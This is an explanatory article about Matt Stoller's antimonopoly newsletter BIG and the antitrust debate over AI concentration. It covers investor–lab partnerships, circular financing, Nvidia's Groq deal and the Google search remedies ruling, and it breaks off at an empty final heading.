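# BIG, Matt Stoller's antimonopoly newsletter, and its coverage of AI concentration

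## The newsletter, its author and the antimonopoly view

BIG is an email newsletter about monopoly power in the American economy. Matt Stoller, a former congressional aide, has written it since 2019 and publishes it on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. He is also research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement. Issues from spring 2026 covered concert tickets, ambulance companies and a ban on data centres in Maine. Stoller approaches artificial intelligence as he does those industries, by asking who controls it and on what terms. He was writing about Google and Amazon years before they competed to sell AI models.

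### Origins, format and readers

Stoller started the newsletter to promote his book *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy*, which came out in October 2019. His friend Ian Welsh, a blogger, wrote in *Matt Stoller Writes BIG* that the first issues went out in January 2019. In August, in *Google's War on Publisher Paywalls*, Stoller (2019) announced that the name would change from Big to BIG. That issue has the early format of a handful of news items, one longer argument, and a letter from a reader. The letter is from a kidney patient whose insurer would pay for a transplant only at hospitals with long waiting lists.

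By spring 2026 the archive held 787 issues, according to *BIG by Matt Stoller*, a page in the newsletter directory Reletter. Reletter lists BIG as a daily, but 787 issues in a little over seven years is about two a week. A weekly digest, the Monopoly Round-Up, goes to paying subscribers. Posts on a single subject are often free, including Stoller's report of the jury verdict against Ticketmaster and a guest article by the lawyer Dan Geller on private equity in the ambulance business.

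The newsletter had about 85,000 subscribers in 2023. By September 2024, Substack's description of it, preserved in RSS Parrot's *BIG by Matt Stoller*, gave the number as "hundreds of thousands". The host of a later podcast interview, America's Why Project's *How Monopoly Capitalism Challenges American Democracy*, used the same phrase. Neither gave an exact number. Substack totals normally include free readers as well as paying ones, so the figure indicates the newsletter's reach rather than its income.

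### How Stoller came to antitrust

Stoller came to antimonopoly work through the financial crisis. He told early subscribers in *Who am I?* that he had worked in the House of Representatives on the Federal Reserve, foreclosures and Dodd-Frank, the 2010 bank reform law, and had later advised the Senate Budget Committee. In 2016 he joined Open Markets, a team of antimonopoly researchers inside the think tank New America. The following year Open Markets publicly praised a European fine on Google, and New America soon asked the group to leave. Stoller and several colleagues left Open Markets in 2020 to found the American Economic Liberties Project, which takes no corporate money. Since 2024 he has also hosted Organized Money, a weekly podcast about corporate consolidation, with David Dayen of the magazine The American Prospect.

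Stoller has allies in both parties. He has backed policies of Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Josh Hawley, who investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general.

*Goliath* gives the history behind the newsletter. Stoller tells much of it through Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who fought banks and chain stores in Congress from 1929 until younger Democrats removed him as chairman of the House Banking Committee in 1975. In Stoller's account, the New Deal dispersed economic power, and economists, bankers and liberal intellectuals later persuaded both parties to stop keeping it dispersed. A critical review from the left, The Nation's *Is Anti-Monopolism Enough?*, argues that the economy of Stoller's golden age was run by giant steel and car companies that set wages and prices in bargains with unions and the White House. On that reading, organised labour spread the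 wealth, and *Goliath* gives labour little attention. The objection matters for AI too, since a market with many competing AI companies could still leave workers worse off.

### Two ways of judging a company

The main concern of American antitrust law has changed more than once. According to the historian Lamoreaux (2019), enforcers in the early twentieth century policed how large firms treated competitors, the post-war generation was preoccupied with market power, and the focus turned to consumer welfare late in the century. *The Arc of Antitrust* (2024) credits the last change to the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers that included George Stigler and Robert Bork. They pointed out that a firm may hold a large market share because it is more efficient, in which case the share is not evidence of harm.

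Out of their work came the consumer welfare standard, the test that has dominated US antitrust since about 1980. Judges who apply it ask whether a business practice leaves consumers better or worse off. A law professor who defends the test, Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, sets out the arithmetic. A buyer's surplus is the most she would have paid minus the price:

consumer surplus = valuation − price

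Someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 gains $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains across everyone in the market, with zero for people who do not buy. Better quality makes a product worth more to buyers, so the consumer welfare test covers quality as well as prices.

The antimonopoly view, also called New Brandeisian after Justice Louis Brandeis, holds that law should disperse private economic power because such power can harm democracy as well as raise prices. Stoller described two principles to America's Why Project: nobody should have too much power, and the law should prevent conflicts of interest where it can. Freedom in this tradition means independence from arbitrary coercion, whether by a state or a company.

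Stoller's 2019 issue on paywalls shows how the two approaches differ. Many newspapers let visitors read a few articles a month before asking them to pay. Readers could avoid the limit by using their browser's private mode, so publishers learned to detect that mode and block it. Google then planned to make detection impossible in Chrome, its free browser, which had roughly 60% of the market. If a reader values an article at $1 but will not buy a subscription, removing the block lets her read it for free and gain $1. The total gain across such readers makes the change look good for consumers.

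Stoller objected that Google profits from search advertising, that paywalls slow the flow of traffic through its search engine, and that one division was now setting terms for publishers that might benefit another. He called this "governing power". He conceded that Google might have had legitimate reasons, that only a third of newspapers used metered paywalls, and that he was not fully convinced the change mattered. These concessions do not undermine his complaint, which is about who gets to decide.

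A court could still find against Google under the consumer welfare standard. If publishers responded by ending free samples or cutting their reporting, readers would lose, and Hovenkamp counts lost quality and lost innovation as harms. But the plaintiff would have to prove that readers lost out. Proving harm to publishers would not be enough, because shoppers can benefit even when businesses suffer, as local grocers do when Costco opens in a new town.

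Stoller's best example of what such proof can miss is the market for rare-earth magnets. Chinese producers sold the magnets so cheaply that American companies could not profitably make their own. Buyers gained for years, and the market was tiny. Then China threatened to cut off supply, and manufacturers of cars and missiles found that they had no alternative. Stoller argued in that interview that economists overlook this kind of risk because they cannot easily measure it. That overstates the case, since economists do study supply risk, but an antitrust court weighing this year's prices might well not consider it.

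Hovenkamp disputes the political half of the argument. He says the available evidence does not show that market concentration is a major driver of corporate influence, and that breaking up large firms would change little because small ones can lobby together through trade associations. He considers campaign finance law the better tool. This is persuasive about lobbying, but less so about the power Stoller described when he said that a candidate today cares more about Facebook's rules than about those of the Federal Election Commission. A platform has that power without making any donation, and campaign finance law does not cover it.

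### Four legal tools

US enforcers have to work through statutes, whatever view one takes of antitrust's purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1914, under Woodrow Wilson, whom Brandeis had advised, it added the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Nation's *This Budding Movement Wants to Smash Monopolies* recounts this history. Four provisions matter most for AI.

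| Provision | What it covers | What the plaintiff must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that restrain trade, above all between competitors | An agreement and, except for plain abuses such as price-fixing, that it harms competition on balance |
| Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopolization: gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out | Monopoly power in a defined market, plus exclusionary conduct |
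| Clayton Act, section 7 | Mergers, and purchases of shares or assets | That the deal may substantially lessen competition |
| FTC Act, section 5 | "Unfair methods of competition" | That the method is unfair; only the FTC can bring the case |

Section 1 can also apply to contracts between a supplier and a customer, such as a customer's promise to buy from no one else. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that monopoly power violates section 2 only when it is accompanied by anticompetitive conduct, so a company does not break the law by winning every customer with a better model.

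Section 7 lets enforcers challenge a purchase before any harm occurs, and its words "shares or assets" cover some minority stakes as well as full takeovers. Section 5 is the broadest of the four and the least certain. Fiona Scott Morton and Mariah Smith, writing for the antitrust publication ProMarket, describe it as long dormant. They see a novel advance in the FTC's use of it against three pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate US drug prices. One of the three has settled.

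### The AI supply chain

These laws might reach companies at four layers of the AI industry. The first layer is chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models; Nvidia is the leading designer. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google put the chips in data centres and rent them out. The industry refers to chips and data centres together as compute. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use compute to build the most capable models. The last layer is distribution, meaning the phones, browsers, search engines and office programs through which people use the models.

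Google is present in all four. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, distinguishes two ways a company in that position can favour itself. If it controls an input, it can refuse to supply rivals, as when a cloud provider denies compute to a competing lab. If it controls access to customers, it can keep rivals from reaching them, through exclusive contracts or by tying its own model to a product people already use. Among other measures, the article proposes amending the Sherman Act and, as a last resort, nationalising the supply of compute. Both go well beyond the enforcement of existing law that Stoller favours.

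Distribution has become a more pressing issue with the spread of personal agents, AI programs that book, buy and fill in forms for their users. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that one or a few companies could control these agents. The underlying report comes from the Open Markets Institute, Stoller's former employer, and should not be attributed to him.

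Scholars disagree about why AI might concentrate. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes the idea that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than several. Its introduction traces this idea to both New Brandeisian scholars and mainstream economists. Breaking up a natural monopoly raises costs, so it makes more sense to regulate it like a railway or a power company. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), two law professors who thank Stoller for his suggestions, include utility-style rules and public alternatives among their antimonopoly tools for AI. If the market is not a natural monopoly, concentration owes more to deals and conduct, which is where antitrust is strongest.

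In *How to fight monopoly*, Yglesias (2026) would look first at barriers to entry. He notes that Hollywood's studios have merged repeatedly, yet by mid-November the independent studio A24 had one of the ten biggest films of 2026, which he attributes to the few barriers to entry in film-making. In AI, the barriers are higher at some layers than at others. A start-up can build an application on someone else's model for very little money, but training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute.

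### Advocacy, reputation and evidence

BIG openly combines reporting with advocacy. When a House subcommittee finished its sixteen-month investigation of Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon in 2020, Stoller explained the findings in *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies* and, in the same issue, invited readers to his organisation's event against food-delivery apps.

Politico's 2023 profile called *Goliath* the founding history of the New Brandeisian movement and described Stoller as "dogmatic" in his belief that breaking up monopolies should come before nearly any other cause or political friendship. The technology writer Ed Zitron introduced him in *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies* (2024) as "America's leading voice on monopoly and antitrust matters", and Welsh called his knowledge encyclopedic.

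The economics blogger Noah Smith's criticism carries more weight than most because he has argued for years that market power harms the economy. In *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, on his blog Noahpinion, he complains that the movement blames monopoly for nearly everything and treats its opponents as paid agents. Much of his evidence concerns people other than Stoller, chiefly Barry Lynn of Open Markets, who has separately rejected a similar portrait in The Atlantic as a misrepresentation. Smith does cite one of Stoller's BIG posts, "An Abundance of Sleaze", about the "abundance" movement of liberals who want government to make building easier.

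How much that criticism weakens BIG's case about AI depends on the evidence for each claim. Stoller uses three kinds. The first, company deals and accounts, can show who owns a stake in whom, who pays whom, and how far one company depends on another, but not whether the arrangement is illegal or leaves anyone worse off.

Court cases produce evidence that companies would never publish voluntarily, including internal emails and sworn testimony. Stoller valued this evidence enough to help run a separate free newsletter on the Google antitrust trial, which ran to 86 issues according to Reletter's *Big Tech on Trial*. A judge's finding is the strongest evidence BIG can cite, but it covers one market over one period, so a finding about search engines doesn't settle anything about chatbots.

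The rest are arguments about motive and law. They include a September 2026 essay that, according to Belshaw's summary in *Big Tech & AI* (2026), blames the trouble with AI on a failure to enforce existing laws. A writer making this kind of legal argument can identify a statute that seems to fit the facts, but only a court can confirm that it does. Arguments about motive are weaker. If a frontier lab would profit from a rule its chief executive recommends, readers have good reason to examine the case for the rule, but the motive doesn't settle whether that case is sound.

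## What company deals and accounts show about control of AI

In September 2026 Stoller and Dayen released an episode of Organized Money about AI companies' liability, under the line "All the money in the world, and absolutely no liability." The money is easier to trace than the liability, because listed companies have to report it and regulators can demand the contracts. The most detailed charges about the deals come from people who share Stoller's view of antitrust, among them Senator Warren and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025. The charges are theirs, not BIG's, but they concern what Stoller asks about every industry, which is who controls a company and on what terms.

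### How an investor gains a hold without a merger

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute before the model brings in any revenue. Groza (2025) writes in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* that OpenAI addressed this problem in 2019 by taking $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft eventually put in more than $13 billion, according to the newsletter Universe of AI.

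In such a deal, the investor gets shares in the lab, which gain value if the lab does and may carry votes. The lab also promises to spend money on the investor's cloud. Fortune (2023) reported that an undisclosed part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than cash. OpenAI could not spend these credits elsewhere. As the lab's engineers fit their software to one company's data centres, moving to another provider becomes slow and expensive.

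For years Microsoft had the exclusive right among cloud providers to run OpenAI's models, so a business that wanted them from a cloud provider had to use Azure. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology in its own products. Some deals also give the investor consultation rights, which require the lab to tell the investor about major decisions, or seek its agreement, before acting.

If the two companies then fall out, the lab could lose its funding and its compute at the same time, while the investor keeps the right to use the technology. An investor in that position can often get its way without a majority of the shares.

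In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on three partnerships, Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic, using information the agency had compelled companies to provide. They found that the cloud providers held significant equity and rights to a share of revenue, and that some also had consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could limit other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it costlier for a lab to switch clouds, and give the cloud providers sensitive information that their rivals lack. They did not find that the partnerships had broken the law.

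British merger law recognises degrees of control, the lowest of which is "material influence" over a company's policy. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The authority added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The finding supports the claim that a partnership can bring influence without a takeover, but not the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

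### Microsoft's weakening hold on OpenAI

Later in March 2025, Groza argued that recent events had "all but erased" worries about OpenAI's independence. The two companies had been drifting apart since June 2024. A few days after the UK decision, OpenAI announced a $12 billion deal with CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company.

When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion. Winvesta's *The $135 billion fortress*, an article for investors, puts Microsoft's investment at $13.8 billion, so the stake was worth nearly ten times as much on paper. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new compute contracts. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032. Products that OpenAI built with other companies for its API,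 which businesses use to connect their software to its models, still had to run on Azure. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models ended in 2026. According to a post on longform.social, Google and Amazon can now offer the models on their own clouds, while Microsoft keeps its stake and a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. No court ordered the change, though the FTC's open investigation of Microsoft may have contributed to it. OpenAI also needed more compute than one supplier could easily provide.

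The size of a stake in a company does not reliably show who controls it. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, but the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic separated investment from voting power even more thoroughly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of nonvoting stock whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". One share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses the majority of the directors, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that founders and employees together can overrule it.

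Amazon's terms fit this pattern. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's accounts list $8 billion of notes that are converting into non-voting shares, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute. The figures for Google are less certain. The investment site Parameter reports that Google has pledged up to $40 billion and holds about 14% of Anthropic.

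| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | More than $13 billion | $8 billion, with an option for $5 billion more | Up to $40 billion pledged |
| Stake | About 27% | Notes converting to non-voting shares | About 14%, as reported |
| Lab's promised cloud spending | A further $250 billion, agreed in 2025 | More than $100 billion over ten years | $200 billion over five years |
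| Sole right to host the lab's models | Ended in 2026 | No | No |

Amazon and Google do not have voting control of Anthropic. The remaining argument for their control is that Anthropic depends on them. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) summarises a book by Cecilia Rikap, who argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at the centre of networks of smaller companies that they dominate without owning. Anthropic's spending commitments partly support her view. But Anthropic also has some bargaining power, because it buys from several suppliers and uses three kinds of chip. According to an analysis by InterCapital, one of its contracts, worth up to $45 billion, also lets either side leave with 90 days' notice.

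Google's position is the most awkward of the three because it owns part of Anthropic, sells it chips and cloud services, and competes with it through Gemini. Stoller's second principle, that the law should prevent conflicts of interest where it can, would count against that arrangement even if Google never cast a vote.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made these stakes much easier to value. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. If Google still held 14%, its stake was worth about $245 billion.

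### Circular financing

A company that invests in its own customer can get the money back as sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab. The lab spends $8 billion of this on chips that cost the chipmaker $2 billion to make. New investors then buy shares in the lab at twice the price. The chipmaker now has a stake worth $20 billion and reports the extra $10 billion as income.

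| Invented example, $ billion | Chipmaker's cash | Its revenue | Its profit | Its stake in the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys shares in the lab | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sells chips to the lab | +6 | 8 | +6 | 10 |
| Lab's share price doubles | 0 | 0 | +10 | 20 |
| **Total so far** | **−4** | **8** | **+16** | **20** |
| Lab fails | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| **Final total** | **−4** | **8** | **−4** | **0** |

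Before the failure, the chipmaker reports $16 billion of profit while its cash falls by $4 billion. The chips are real, and this need not involve fraud. If the lab's customers pay enough for its services to fund the next chip order, the chipmaker has helped a good customer get started, but if they don't, its profits turn out to have been temporary.

Paper gains on stakes in AI labs are already large. According to an analysis quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their ordinary operations in the first quarter of 2026. The analysis attributes this income to paper gains and estimates that it raised the combined earnings of S&P 500 companies by about 12%. A fall in the labs' valuations would reverse those gains.

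Some of the loops are hard to see from any one company's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors describe a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, with the details spread across the filings of four other companies. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns that weak AI revenue could therefore hit chipmakers, labs, cloud operators and lenders all at once.

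Company announcements are a much worse guide to control of AI than accounts. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, the largest of what Fortune (2025) called a series of "circular" deals with its own customers. By early 2026 it was hinting at something closer to $20 billion, according to *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (Marcus, 2026). In May the news digest AI the News That's Fit to Prompt put that year's figure at $30 billion. Nvidia's shares later fell 4.5% in one morning after reports that it might guarantee the financing of an OpenAI data centre, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) put the guarantees under discussion at almost $250 billion. A guarantee costs little unless the borrower can't pay, in which case Nvidia would lose a major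 customer and owe the debts it had guaranteed.

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that demand for AI is not merely circular. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so customers must have paid for most of the compute it had used so far. But its compute commitments come to roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to meet them.

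### Nvidia and the licence-and-hire deal

Nvidia controls roughly 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, the processors most AI developers use, according to a March 2026 letter from the Democratic senators Warren and Blumenthal to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. That share excludes chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs but are used by Anthropic for similar work. A court that counted them would find that Nvidia had a smaller share. However, these chips only partly ease worries about concentration, because two of the three largest cloud providers own them.

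Groq is a start-up that designs chips for running trained AI models. On Christmas Eve 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs. It also agreed to hire Groq's chief executive, its president and many other key staff, but it did not buy the company. US companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, and non-exclusive licences and hiring don't normally count as such purchases. Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

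Regulators can treat these licence-and-hire deals as mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, and licensed its models for about $650 million. That September the UK competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. US merger law might also cover the Groq deal, but enforcers would need to show that Groq would probably have become a serious rival to Nvidia.

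Warren went further in December 2026, when Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. She told CNBC that "maybe we'd like to see these guys broken up", in an interview quoted in The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?* (2026). She said that any company that acts as if it is above the law is too big, and that the government should apply the antitrust laws. Huang denied at the hearing that he had lied about the chips.

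Smuggling, if it happened, would break export law but would not by itself make Nvidia an illegal monopolist. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024) had made a better antitrust argument when it accused Nvidia of locking in customers by bundling products and software, a practice already under scrutiny in France. A monopolization case needs this kind of conduct. Curi (2026), in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*, expects Warren to take over the Banking Committee in January and be able to pursue subpoenas. Subpoenas could produce useful documents, but only an enforcer or another plaintiff can ask a court for a break-up.

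### Concentrated layers, competing labs

Critics of the AI industry often say both that a few companies control AI and that the labs compete so fiercely that they probably lose money. These claims are easier to reconcile when chips, cloud and labs are judged separately. Otherwise they seem inconsistent, because a monopolist ought to be profitable.

The labs compete with one another. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of the lab xAI, but said the lead might not last. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI by the third quarter. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025) treats the partnerships as a sign of competition, noting that Google struck a deal with Anthropic within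 a month of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. That is a fair description of the labs, but it is less reassuring about cloud computing, because the new entrants relied on the established companies' money and computers to grow.

Cloud providers can do well whichever lab wins. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that demand for cloud services is the quickest route to profit from AI, which puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the best position. Nvidia also sells to competing labs. Competition among the labs can enrich their suppliers, because each lab has to buy more compute to keep up.

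The claim about losses is out of date, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in its third quarter. He attributes its headline loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of its stock, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Early in the year, Marcus was still describing OpenAI as burning many billions of dollars annually.

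### Size, barriers to entry and a possible bust

Some economists object to treating a company's size as a threat in itself. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls the warning about a handful of dominant firms "mostly wrong." On this view, a large company does little harm as long as others can still enter its market. Barnett (2026) notes that many firms have entered the AI market and that it has grown a lot since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of millions of users.

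In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. The journalist Lovely reported that it rivalled o1, then OpenAI's flagship, on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia then lost $589 billion of market value in a day, a record according to Project Syndicate (2025). The lowest cost figures in circulation covered a single training run, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Even so, a company outside the American partnerships had come close to matching the best models, which suggests that the barriers to building a good model were lower than investors had thought.

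Khan (2025), in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, drew a different lesson, calling DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", a warning about what happens to American technology without enough competition. Her argument is compatible with the objection about barriers. If new competitors keep large companies in check, then exclusive contracts and the absorption of start-ups' staff matter because they can block entry. Antitrust law can deal with both, but it can do much less about the cost of a data centre.

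Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways and warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Unlike most AI labs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI that could sustain them through a bust. The law might also help the buyers, since US courts can allow an otherwise illegal merger when the target is about to fail and no available buyer would harm competition less.

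Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could survive a crash and support later innovation, but that infrastructure owners will probably capture more of the gains than in earlier booms. The economist Sharma would use antitrust enforcement to deflate the bubble before the public has to pay for it, and opposes the US government taking stakes in the leading AI companies. Timing matters for that proposal because a regulator can block a merger between two healthy companies far more easily than it can rescue a lab that has run out of money.

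## What court cases and investigations show about antitrust and AI

Much of what US courts have established about competition in AI comes from a case about search engines. The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act by protecting its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results.

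### The search monopoly and the remedies

Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. The payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. A search engine improves by recording what people type and click, so the contracts also kept rivals from getting the data they needed to catch up. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

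A second trial, in spring 2025, dealt with the remedy. Mehta ruled on it that September in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| Government's request | Mehta's decision |
| --- | --- |
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sell Android if competition has not revived after five years | Refused |
| Stop nearly all payments for distributing search | Refused, though he may reconsider |
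| End exclusive contracts | Granted, including for Google's Gemini app |
| Share search data with rivals | Granted in a narrower form |
| Supply rivals with search results and ads | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Stop favouring its own products | Refused |
| Keep the judgment in force for up to ten years | Six years |

In deciding whether Google should have to sell Chrome, Mehta followed a standard that the appeals court in Washington set in 2001, when it threw out an order to split Microsoft. Before breaking up a company, a judge needs clear evidence that its illegal conduct, rather than a better product, produced the monopoly. Google's contracts had helped it, but so had the quality of its search engine and years of investment. Over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market at issue, and the browser depends on Google's own data centres and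 engineers. The government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

That standard hinders antimonopoly enforcement more than the loss of one browser sale does, because nearly every dominant company has some lawful advantages that its lawyers can always point to.

### How chatbots entered the case

No witness at the first trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies trial put them at the centre of the case.

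Google argued that a ruling about search could not cover chatbots, since nobody had proved that it monopolized AI. Mehta disagreed because of how chatbots use search. A model's training ends on some date, and the model sometimes makes things up, so many chatbots send a query based on the user's question to a search engine and use the results in their answer. This is called grounding, and a better search engine leads to better answers. OpenAI had asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google had declined.

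Mehta also had a precedent in the Microsoft litigation, where a court extended the remedy to server software because it was the newest threat to Windows, though the original case had not focused on it.

AI widened the order, but it also made Mehta more cautious about the harshest remedies. He found that the AI market was highly competitive, with new entrants, plenty of capital and no lasting leader in quality. He did not accept Google's claim that AI had already made search competitive. Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine without winning any new default contracts, and Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, had left the market. But he thought well-funded AI companies were in a better position to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google would not outbid them for distribution.

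### What the order means for AI products

Google is no longer allowed to require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, or to pay them on condition that they keep rival AI products off their devices. It also may not tie payments for Gemini to the placement of search or make payments depend on a commitment of more than a year.

Google may still pay for placement, and its contract with Samsung, which began in January 2025, suggests how much it may still do. Google pays Samsung fixed sums, plus a bounty for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue. In return, Samsung must install Gemini and make it the assistant that opens when the user holds down the side key or says the wake phrase. Samsung can also offer other companies' assistants and can leave the deal each year. A critic quoted by Tsai in *Google Search Remedies* asked whether such a deal would be a forbidden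 exclusive or a permitted payment for a default. Under Mehta's terms, it looks like a permitted payment.

Mehta rewrote the definition of a "qualified competitor" so that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply for Google's search data. Applicants must plan to compete in or with the search market and meet security standards. The data include parts of Google's web index and records of how users interact with results, but not advertising data. According to a news report that Tsai excerpts, competitors get a single snapshot of some of this material at marginal cost. They can also buy Google's search results for five years, but for no more than 40% of their queries in the first year. The limit is meant to give them a reason to build their own systems.

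### Stoller's reading and the judge's defenders

Stoller and Dayen recorded Organized Money's *Emergency Pod* the day after the ruling. Stoller called Mehta "totally incoherent" on AI. Mehta had found that AI had not weakened Google's dominance in search and had, if anything, strengthened it, yet he relied on the investment in AI to justify letting the payments continue.

Both positions can be right, since a technology may leave a monopoly intact this year and undermine it later. The payments are a harder problem, because Mehta admitted in his ruling that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it can pay more, so the forces that had kept the market from changing would remain. Dayen read this passage aloud and called the ruling cowardly.

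Mehta feared that a ban would hurt everyone except Google. Apple might keep Google as the default without being paid, which would save Google tens of billions of dollars, while Mozilla might go out of business. He also cited a study predicting that making Bing the default would cut Google's market share but cause a large loss of consumer surplus, because many users who prefer Google would never switch back. Stoller objected that a judge who has found a monopoly in search should not excuse it for the sake of phones, "this totally other product". Mehta was also uneven in his caution. He refused the ban because of the risk of harms he could not predict with any certainty, but he dismissed as too speculative the government economist's estimate that a ban could move 31% of the market to rivals.

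Stoller is less convincing when he says that Mehta ignored a Supreme Court rule requiring judges to end illegal monopolies. By his own account, he was in the courtroom when Mehta asked about ending the monopoly and the government's lawyers said they were not asking for that. He blamed both the judge and poor management at the Justice Department. *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta's Act of Judicial Cowardice*, from Stoller's employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, makes the same legal argument and adds that the standard of causation was unrealistic.

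Tsai also excerpts a post, apparently from BIG, that says the remedy "is obviously going to fail", mainly because Google's executives, unlike Microsoft's after the earlier case, were not chastened by the trial.

Judge Mehta's defenders mostly argue that he matched the remedy to the violation. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) supports his refusal to order a breakup but criticises the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct. ITIF's *Response to Google Wins, We Lose* (2025) stresses that he applied the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini to protect competition in AI. According to Techdirt's *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies*, Apple and Mozilla made Google the default because their users wanted it, so a tougher order risked hurting the companies it was meant to help.

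William Kovacic, a law professor and former FTC chairman, told Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* that Mehta was working within fairly conservative case law. He said many observers think the 2002 Microsoft remedy, also a set of conduct rules, turned out much better than expected.

### Google since the ruling

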